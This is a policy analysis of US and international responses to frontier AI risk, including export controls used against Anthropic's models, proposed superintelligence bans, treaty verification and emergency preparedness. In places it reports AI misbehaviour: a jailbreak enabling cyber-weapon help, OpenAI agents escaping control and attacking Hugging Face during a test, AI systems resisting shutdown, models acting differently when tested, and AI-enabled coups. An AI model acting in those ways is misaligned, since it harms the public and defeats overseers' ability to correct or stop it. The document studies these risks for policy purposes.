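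The majority pointed out that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and held that a bad motive isn't necessary. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. Unlike Lin, the judges thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy. They held that the lack of early notice did no harm, because Anthropic had since made its case to Hegseth and lost.

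Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering deliberate subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that the next AI supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology industry association, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

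Henderson's warning is hard to answer because every AI company changes its models' behaviour when it trains a new version, so almost any of them could meet the definition as the majority reads it. The Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, as Lin acknowledged, and could have simply ended the contract.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The same conduct by the same officials was thus unlawful under a narrow definition and lawful under a broad one. The wording of the trigger did more to restrain the Pentagon than judges' willingness to second-guess the department, which is a practical lesson for anyone drafting a power to block AI models.

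On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The label under the 2018 law remains in force unless a court rules otherwise.

### How export controls apply to software

The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, either to all countries or to certain ones. The list includes software and technical information as well as goods. It is based on a permanent law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so officials can restrict exports without declaring an emergency.

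Officials can also apply export controls to technology shared within the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague counts as exporting it to China, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

Changing the list normally takes time, but Commerce can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter. In it, the department tells the company that a particular export now needs a licence because of how someone might use the item. The requirement applies at once, without a public draft or comment period. Nvidia received such a letter on 26 August 2022 and immediately needed a licence to sell certain AI chips to China and Russia.

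These letters face few checks. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, but a company can still argue that a decision violates the Constitution.

The controls also have a large gap because they generally do not cover software that its maker has published for anyone to use. Officials can therefore restrict a closed model more easily than an open-weight one, even though the closed model is the only one its developer can correct or withdraw.

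### The shutdown of June 2026

On 2 June Trump issued a directive setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. Three days later he issued a national security memorandum under which no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. On 10 June Amodei published his proposal for mandatory testing.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied wherever those people were, even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. This was the first time the United States had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

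Over the following days the two sides gave conflicting accounts. The government had still not published its legal basis by Monday 15 June. Rozenshtein judged that day that Commerce was most likely relying on its export regulations, which allow it to send "is informed" letters. G7 leaders were meeting in France that week, and European politicians were already asking whether they could rely on American AI. Partial access returned on 26 June, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter.

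Giving the government's side, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a Fable 5 jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

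Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that turned up a few minor software flaws. The government knew about those flaws before Fable 5 came out, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company did not think the discovery justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

Amazon had little reason to invent a problem that would damage Anthropic, since it is a major investor in the company and sells it computing power. But Amazon could be right that the safeguards failed, and Anthropic could be right that the results were minor. Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 matters most because officials could have tested it. If another public model gave the same answers, attackers lost very little when Fable 5 disappeared.

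### Is using a model remotely an export?

It is doubtful whether export controls cover what Commerce ordered. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the department might have been trying to control.

A model's weights fit the rules most easily, because they are a piece of technology that someone could carry abroad. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send requests to the company's computers and get answers back. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be best able to fix the jailbreak.

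The rules also cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and certain hacking tools are controlled. A model's answers that explain how to build such a tool might therefore count as exports. That would be a reason to block those answers, but most users never ask for them.

The letter apparently covered all use of the models by foreigners. Export controls have not traditionally applied when someone abroad uses software that runs on American computers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to such use. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could answer that a ban on all foreign use was the only safe course while the safeguards were unreliable, but that defense depends on how serious the jailbreak was. The controls ended before the courts settled the question.

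### Did the order do more good than harm?

People who favour strong powers can point out that the order worked quickly. Two models that officials considered dangerous were offline on the evening the letter arrived, while Congress has spent months on bills without passing one and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may take years. They can also credit the order with getting a fix from a company that, according to Sacks, had refused to provide one. The restriction was also short, which critics of emergency powers seldom expect.

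An 18-day interruption is too short to help defenders much when open-weight models take roughly four to seven months to catch up, and defenders also lost access to the models during those days. So the benefit depends almost entirely on how much safer the fix made Fable 5.

The drawbacks are easier to see. Commerce had published no standard for how secure a model must be, so Anthropic could not have known that this jailbreak would lead to restrictions, and other developers could not learn from the case what to avoid. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. Restricting only Fable 5 would be reasonable if it had a defect that the others lacked, much as a regulator may recall one car but not its competitors, but it is harder to defend if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5.

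The administration's quarrel with Anthropic made the uneven treatment look worse. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Anthropic had just sued the government and had good reason to wonder whether Commerce officials had acted out of spite, though Hegseth's remark isn't evidence that they did. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, called the order "baffling", partly because the administration had been loosening controls on chip sales to China.

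Allied governments lost access too. Many were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their critical systems, according to Just Security. The Trump administration made the company cut them off a week after Trump had decided that no company should be able to cut American forces off from their AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". If allies respond by buying AI elsewhere, including open-weight models from China, later American orders will protect those allies less.

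The least visible harm may be that companies report fewer problems. Amazon apparently found a weakness and told officials, and Anthropic lost its two best products for most of a month. That gives the next developer a reason to limit outside testing, and may lead a partner who finds a jailbreak to keep quiet. This is a serious problem for a government that relies on companies to reveal dangers. Officials could reduce it by promising developers who report a weakness a fixed time to repair it before restricting the model.

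Adam Thierer called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI, though he also blamed Anthropic for encouraging Washington to control frontier models. The AI researcher Yann LeCun was harsher, saying the company had reaped what it sowed. But the order lacked most of what Amodei had asked for two days earlier, including third-party testing and protection against favouritism. Rozenshtein likewise concluded that Congress should set the standards and the procedure if the government means to switch models on and off. The episode is therefore strong evidence against using export controls this way, but weaker evidence against a statute with the protections Amodei and Rozenshtein want.

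This assessment depends partly on facts that the two accounts don't establish, including whether the jailbreak could have produced a working attack, whether anyone outside the test had used it, and whether officials tried it on competing models. It also depends on what Anthropic changed before the controls ended. The order looks like a crude but effective safety recall if Anthropic made a substantial repair. If Anthropic changed little, the government shut down two models for 18 days and then accepted roughly the same risk as before.

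### What the existing powers miss

Trump said in September that the government already has enough power over AI. To test that claim, the table pairs each action officials might want to take with the closest existing law.

| What officials want to do | Closest existing power | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what a developer has trained | DPA, Title VII | The power may lapse, and critics doubt that it covers continuing reports |
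| Keep a model out of the military's systems | Supply chain laws | None, under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading |
| Stop foreigners from using a closed model | Export controls | Remote use may not be an export |
| Stop everyone from using a closed model | Export controls, if the developer can't sort its users | A developer that checks nationality can go on serving Americans |
| Stop the release of an open-weight model | None that clearly applies | Export controls generally exempt published software |
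| Stop a dangerous test inside a company | None that clearly applies | No president has used DPA Title I to restrict a technology in this way |

The June order removed Fable 5 from the American market only because Anthropic's records didn't reliably show its customers' nationality. If AI companies start verifying nationality, the same order would leave a model available to every American, including criminals.

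Presidents can also use a milder tool, which is to attach conditions to federal contracts. The conditions must be reasonably connected with economical and efficient purchasing, but courts apply that test leniently. A president could, for example, have agencies buy AI only from developers that let outsiders test their models. The Pentagon, by contrast, used its buying power to demand fewer restrictions. Contract conditions would not bind a developer willing to give up federal business.

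Existing powers are weakest against loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, before OpenAI had sold or exported anything, and none of these laws clearly lets officials halt such a test. To halt one, a president would have to stretch the Defense Production Act or rely on the company to stop voluntarily.

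## Should governments pause, ban or take over the most advanced AI development?

Some politicians and researchers want governments to do much more than fill gaps in existing law. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a treaty that would halt the most advanced AI development worldwide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would end up running this development itself.

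Each proposal works only if officials can recognise dangerous systems before anyone builds them, rivals comply or can be stopped, and the people who gain the new powers do not abuse them.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the ban covers systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The definition seems to have narrowed after the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, also covered AI that merely matched people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily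 modify to do so.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the European Union's threshold. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

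People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The bill's sponsors argue that AI companies have already accepted the principle of stopping. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to halt or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. OpenAI shelved a model later that month but kept developing others. Some AI company employees support the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence,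 create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

Nobody can say how long the pause would last. The closest recent comparison is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010. It opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, two and a half years after the law passed. Requiring the department to be "fully staffed" also gives the president and the Senate a lot of influence. A president who wanted to prolong the pause could leave posts empty, and one who opposed it could fill them quickly and approve weak rules.

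### Would the ban cover AI already in use?

The bill would also ban systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The six it lists include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, even for use only inside a company.

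Reason's main criticism, that this would outlaw current AI, seems right. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said today's models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The trait of deceiving people is even broader than the two traits Reason discusses, since almost any chatbot can mislead someone if a user asks it to play a role.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he is enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model once they are removed. But these assurances concern how officials would enforce the law, and a company's lawyers would have to go by its definitions, which make possession alone a crime.

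The sponsors could set a measurable level for each trait, such as speeding up AI research by a stated factor, but they would need reliable tests, which mostly don't exist yet. A higher level would also give less warning. If AI might soon improve itself, a rule that applies only to systems already far beyond human ability would come too late. Applying it early enough would mean covering useful products too. The wording is broad partly because of a drafting mistake and partly because it is hard to ban something that nobody has built.

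The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, opposes the bill too. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even one lasting years. He objects that a permanent ban by the United States alone would leave it behind other countries, and that the bill underestimates how hard it is to measure what AI can do. He prefers wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that would let companies build more capable and autonomous systems once they had shown an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control those systems.

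In March, a draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted a statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others calling for a conditional ban. They wanted to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely, and strong public support. Congress can repeal any ban, so a conditional ban may differ little in practice from an unconditional one. But a condition would give companies a reason to invest in the safety research that might satisfy it.

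### What the emergency speech changed

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency". Only a president can declare one, so the speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that his bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, though Trump could still veto it.

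Sanders acknowledged that the experts' fears may prove misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That is reasonable if a pause would make people safer, but an American pause would do so only for a while if other countries carried on. Foreign developers might slow down without new American models to learn from, but they are only months behind, and a pause as long as the mortgage rules suggest would give them time to take the lead.

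The sponsors' answer is that the bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory pause at home before such an agreement exists. A domestic pause could still be useful without an agreement if it were short, or if it stopped an American company from building something it couldn't control. In the second case, a Chinese company's being six months behind wouldn't matter unless it then made the same mistake.

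### A narrower ban on self-improvement

In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, and thought some Republicans might support it. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had already announced a broader bill with a temporary ban, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Even Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has written that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

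This narrower ban would leave most products alone, and it would target companies' conduct, which inspectors can observe more easily than what a future model might be able to do. But deciding how much automation counts is difficult. The Sanders-Casar bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. AI already writes code and runs experiments at the leading companies, so a loose definition would cover ordinary programming tools. A very strict definition, covering only a system that trains its successor with no person involved, would let a company escape the ban by having an employee click "approve".

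A workable law might limit the computing power that AI agents can use for experiments and require a named person to authorise each large training run. Inspectors could check both in a company's records. It would be harder to judge whether that person understood what the agents had done, and inspectors would need regular access to internal research, which outsiders rarely see. A foreign company that kept automating its research could pull ahead quickly if self-improvement works as well as people fear. This narrow ban is easier to write than a ban on superintelligence, but it depends just as much on rivals accepting similar limits.

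### How an international halt would work

Researchers at MIRI, including Barnett, have written the most detailed plan for binding those rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, and monitor those above 10^22. People could keep using existing AI.

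MIRI's proposal would ban every training run that uses a large amount of computing power, so no one would have to identify which systems are dangerous. This makes the rule clear, but it would also sacrifice the benefits of large models that are harmless.

Countries that don't trust each other would need to verify five things:

1. They would have to find the existing chips. Owners would declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and intelligence reports.
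2. Owners would move the declared clusters into monitored data centres, where inspectors could count the chips and check that none went missing.
3. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to these data centres. This is probably the easiest part, because so few factories make advanced chips.
4. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training to see whether the developer had described it honestly.
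5. Governments would stop research that made training much cheaper or helped people evade the agreement. They would rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and spies.

The fourth step has become harder since Shavit wrote. Much of today's training has a model attempt problems and rewards it for good answers. Most of the computation is spent producing those attempts, and it looks a lot like the computation used to serve customers. Inspectors may have to monitor or limit how chips exchange data, and a country may fear that this would expose its companies' secrets.

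Hidden chips are a bigger problem. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. The number needed to reach 10^24 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, is

10^24 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 320 chips.

These would use about as much electricity as 400 American homes, which would be easy to conceal. A run of 10^26 operations in the same time would take 32,000 chips and as much electricity as a fair-sized town. The low limit therefore gives a wide margin of safety against dangerous models but makes violations harder to detect. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could have been as low as 10,000. China was not trying to stop the smuggling, but a treaty would require it to.

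The ban on research is the weakest part of the treaty. An undeclared cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so at first governments could safely ignore clusters of that size. But after three years of even the slowest algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, someone with 12 chips could do the equivalent in three months. The treaty would then depend on stopping people from having or sharing ideas about mathematics and software. A person can do much of that work on an ordinary computer, so inspectors couldn't detect it by counting chips.

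Scher and colleagues accept some of this. They think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. But they also think that AI progress could make it less effective and that the political will does not yet exist.

### Would the great powers comply?

Detection helps only if a country that cheats would lose more by being caught than it could gain by succeeding. Let q be the chance that inspectors catch a violation, S the cost of the punishment and G the gain from cheating successfully. A government has reason to comply when

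qS > (1 − q)G.

If a country would gain ten times as much from violating the treaty as it would lose from being punished, inspectors must catch at least 91 percent of violations to deter it. Leaders who think superintelligence would let them dominate the world will consider the gain enormous, so almost no inspection system would be good enough. Leaders who think it would escape their control expect to lose by building it, so they have reason to comply even if inspections are poor. The treaty's prospects therefore depend at least as much on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe about loss of control as on technology.

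Under MIRI's plan, members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. This threat is believable against a small country with one suspicious data centre, but much less so against the United States or China, because attacking either could lead to a nuclear war. The plan would have to restrain both of these countries while relying on them to run it, whereas the nuclear nonproliferation regime never had to disarm a superpower.

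The agreement would also give those two a great deal of power over everyone else. Inspectors would know where nearly all the world's advanced chips are and what companies use them for. A government could abuse this knowledge to spy, or accuse a competitor of violations to hold it back. Inspectors from many countries and a right of appeal would help, but they would slow the response to a real violation.

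### Could the government run the project itself?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build AI that equals and then surpasses people. He thought the government would probably direct the AI companies as it does defence contractors, rather than seize them, and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site.

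He gave three main reasons. Private companies can't protect their weights from Chinese spies. Superintelligence would be a weapon, so it should be under a military chain of command like other weapons. And a secure American lead would leave time to slow down at the most dangerous moment.

The first official support came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to give scientists AI tools and access to government supercomputers. Private companies still run the leading AI projects.

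Aschenbrenner was right that Washington would become far more worried around 2026, but so far officials have only pressured companies from outside. Even in their disputes with Anthropic, neither the Pentagon nor the Commerce Department tried to direct the company's research. Sanders's proposal in June for a public stake in the largest AI companies also differed from a government takeover, since he wanted to use the stake to pay each American $1,000 a year.

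A single project would have advantages for safety. Officials could pause it with one order, whereas five competing companies each have a reason to keep going. It could also protect its model weights better. Hadshar and Davidson (2024) agree in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that a single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but they argue that it might speed up the race with China and would concentrate power dangerously.

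A government with the only superintelligence could face few of the usual checks on its power. Leaders normally need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could replace them, or could be secretly loyal to one leader. A secret project would also have few outsiders to expose its failures, whereas competing companies can expose each other's. The concern is more than theoretical, because the Pentagon, in its dispute with Anthropic, wanted the company's limits on military use removed, and under a state project it might decide whether to keep them.

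A government project could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country about to be overtaken would have strong reasons to sabotage its rival's data centres. They expect this threat to discourage attempts to dominate, as the threat of retaliation discourages nuclear attack. That may be too optimistic, since progress in AI is much harder to detect than a missile launch. Either way, the United States couldn't count on a long, secure lead. The original Manhattan Project didn't provide one either. Soviet spies infiltrated it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

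A takeover would therefore reduce the risk only if the government were more careful than the companies it replaced. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to stay ahead of China. A president with that view would be unlikely to use a lead to slow down.

### Where governments stood on human control in late 2026

In the same speech, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Earlier in September, all members of the G20, a group of major economies that includes China, had endorsed American-led principles that advise against creating regulators just for AI, according to Forkast.

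The language changed in November, when Trump said after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

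The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. China has strong reasons to want American companies to slow down, so the warning could be partly tactical. But it would also make sense if some Chinese officials had begun to take loss of control seriously, which a treaty would require.

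Britain and the United Nations went further than either power. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks. A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

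None of these statements includes a limit on computing power, a count of chips or a penalty. "Human control" is also vague enough for almost anyone to accept, since a company racing towards superintelligence can say that its staff are in charge. In September, Khanna made a more modest and more useful request for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would let both countries practise verification before they depended on it.

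### What the public wants

Americans are worried enough to support strong measures in principle. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation.

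People have also acted on their dislike of the industry. In a Gallup poll, 70 percent opposed building AI data centres in their area, and in November voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them. But someone who votes against a data centre may be thinking of electricity bills or noise. None of the pollsters asked people whether they would still want a pause if it meant slower medical research or a Chinese lead, or whether they would send an engineer to prison for 20 years. The polls show that a politician can propose a ban without seeming extreme, but they give little evidence of how long voters would support one once they felt its drawbacks.

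## Can emergency powers be prepared in advance and kept within limits?

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree to prepare for an emergency. A government could regulate AI lightly today, hire the experts it would need in a crisis, and decide in advance what emergency powers officials would have and when those powers would end. In *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue in detail for the light regulation and the hiring. They are much warier of emergency powers, so the limits on those powers have to come mainly from constitutional theory and existing emergency laws.

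### Light rules and heavy preparation

Winter and Bullock make four assumptions:

1. AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did might arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI could do or which policies would handle it best.
3. Governments will have to oversee a dual-use technology that matters this much to national security.
4. They will need years to build the capacity to do so well.

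The fourth assumption is the reason to start now, because Congress can pass a law in days during a crisis, but an agency can't hire and train people who understand AI models that quickly.

Many of their measures would give the government better information. AI companies would publish what they safely could and send more sensitive test results to a federal office. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule proposed under Biden would have made about five companies send one email every few months. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their job involves dealing with those risks, so an engineer in a different role who noticed a danger might have no protection if the company had broken no law.

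Governments also struggle to hire AI experts, because companies can pay them far more. Winter and Bullock suggest higher salaries, faster hiring and a "reserve corps" of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. Such a reserve would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, since many of the experts would work for AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

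Finally, they want agencies to be able to update the rules. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could, but start-ups would have been less sure whether the law applied to them.

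Winter and Bullock would have the government spend almost unlimited money on these preparations. Their case is strong if their first assumption is right, because a prepared government can wait for evidence more safely.

Winter and Bullock deliberately left out any expansion of emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an apparent abuse of such powers. Yet in a real emergency, people might want the same measures, such as forcing a company to change a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock see no complete solution, but one safeguard they suggest is letting officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

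### Would preparation invite misuse or delay?

Officials who have a new power may look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that better information and staff are hard to abuse. Their reply is convincing for a testing office but less so for a power to suspend models, given how readily American presidents renew emergencies. But the Commerce Department had no power designed for AI in June 2026, and it still cut off access to Fable 5 by using export controls. If officials will act anyway, a law with clear limits may be safer than one written for another purpose.

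Preparation could also come too late. If it takes years, as Winter and Bullock assume, and the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the government will not be ready. Some steps are quick, such as deciding which agency leads the response to each kind of crisis. But people who accept the shortest forecasts have good reason to want restrictions while the government prepares.

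Politicians might also use preparation as an excuse for delay. Funding a testing office is easier than deciding whether to stop a popular product, and a legislature could keep commissioning studies until the danger had arrived. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough, and invite people who want stricter rules to support their programme while continuing to campaign for more. Congress could address the problem more firmly by setting deadlines and writing down which findings will lead to action.

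### Detecting, deciding, containing and recovering

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) defined AI emergency preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats from AI. Officials would have to notice the danger, establish who has the authority to act, contain the threat and help society recover.

RAND tested American readiness in 2025 by running the same two-hour exercise with four groups, which included current and former US officials. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players acted as senior national security officials after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was responsible until a week later in the game, when they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around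 the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from further action, for example near Taiwan. If rogue AI agents had attacked, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly and a channel to China set up in advance. They also identified steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

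Players in every group wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems without shutting down everything, but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know where the systems were and get help from many companies, some of them foreign. Smith and colleagues chose an extreme scenario, so the exercises don't show how likely such an attack is. They are better evidence of what experienced officials think they lack.

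Containing rogue AI could itself do great harm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents from cases where an AI system resists the people trying to stop it. For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For AI systems that resist, he recommends planned steps of increasing severity, from isolating some computers to shutting down parts of the internet and, in the worst case, the power supply.

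Gruetzemacher wants backup supplies in place before a crisis, because people depend on electricity for medical equipment and food as well as data centres. He argues that leaders will be more willing to order a necessary shutdown if they know people can survive it. Leaders would also have to remove the threat before restoring service, since a hidden copy of the AI could start again. Automatic circuit-breakers seem the easiest of these measures to introduce now, because engineers can test them and reset them quickly after a false alarm.

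### China's emergency planning

China's February 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in a September 2025 guide, which sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guide tells AI companies to prepare in advance, monitor their systems, act quickly and review their response afterward. This gives companies and officials a shared procedure, which American players in the RAND exercises lacked.

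China's procedure may not be enough to contain a dangerous AI system. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers commit in advance to safety measures. China is also a poor model for limiting emergency powers, because no independent court or opposition party can stop the government from abusing them.

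### How would anyone know that an emergency had begun?

An emergency law needs a trigger low enough to allow a timely response but high enough to avoid constant false alarms. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. Governments also depend heavily on developers to notice the warning signs, and a model may behave differently during tests than in use.

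Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a set of triggers for escalating AI incidents and tested it on ten cases, some with structured variations. Five cases qualified for international action and two for a milder alert, while three were discarded. The exercise was small, and the researchers were testing their own design, but it exposed several weaknesses in existing laws.

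One weakness of many triggers is that they apply only after harm has happened. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late to stop the thief from copying them. World Health Organization rules are a better precedent because they require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would similarly treat stolen weights, a developer's loss of control over its model, and AI help with weapons of mass destruction as emergencies before anyone confirms harm.

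Governments can also miss a pattern if the law has them judge incidents one at a time. European financial rules require banks to assess computer failures with the same cause together. A similar rule for AI might have drawn attention to OpenAI's repeated losses of control over its agents, if enough of the 80 or more losses happened before the attack on Hugging Face. For ongoing harms, such as chatbots worsening some users' mental health, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal rise instead of declaring a permanent emergency.

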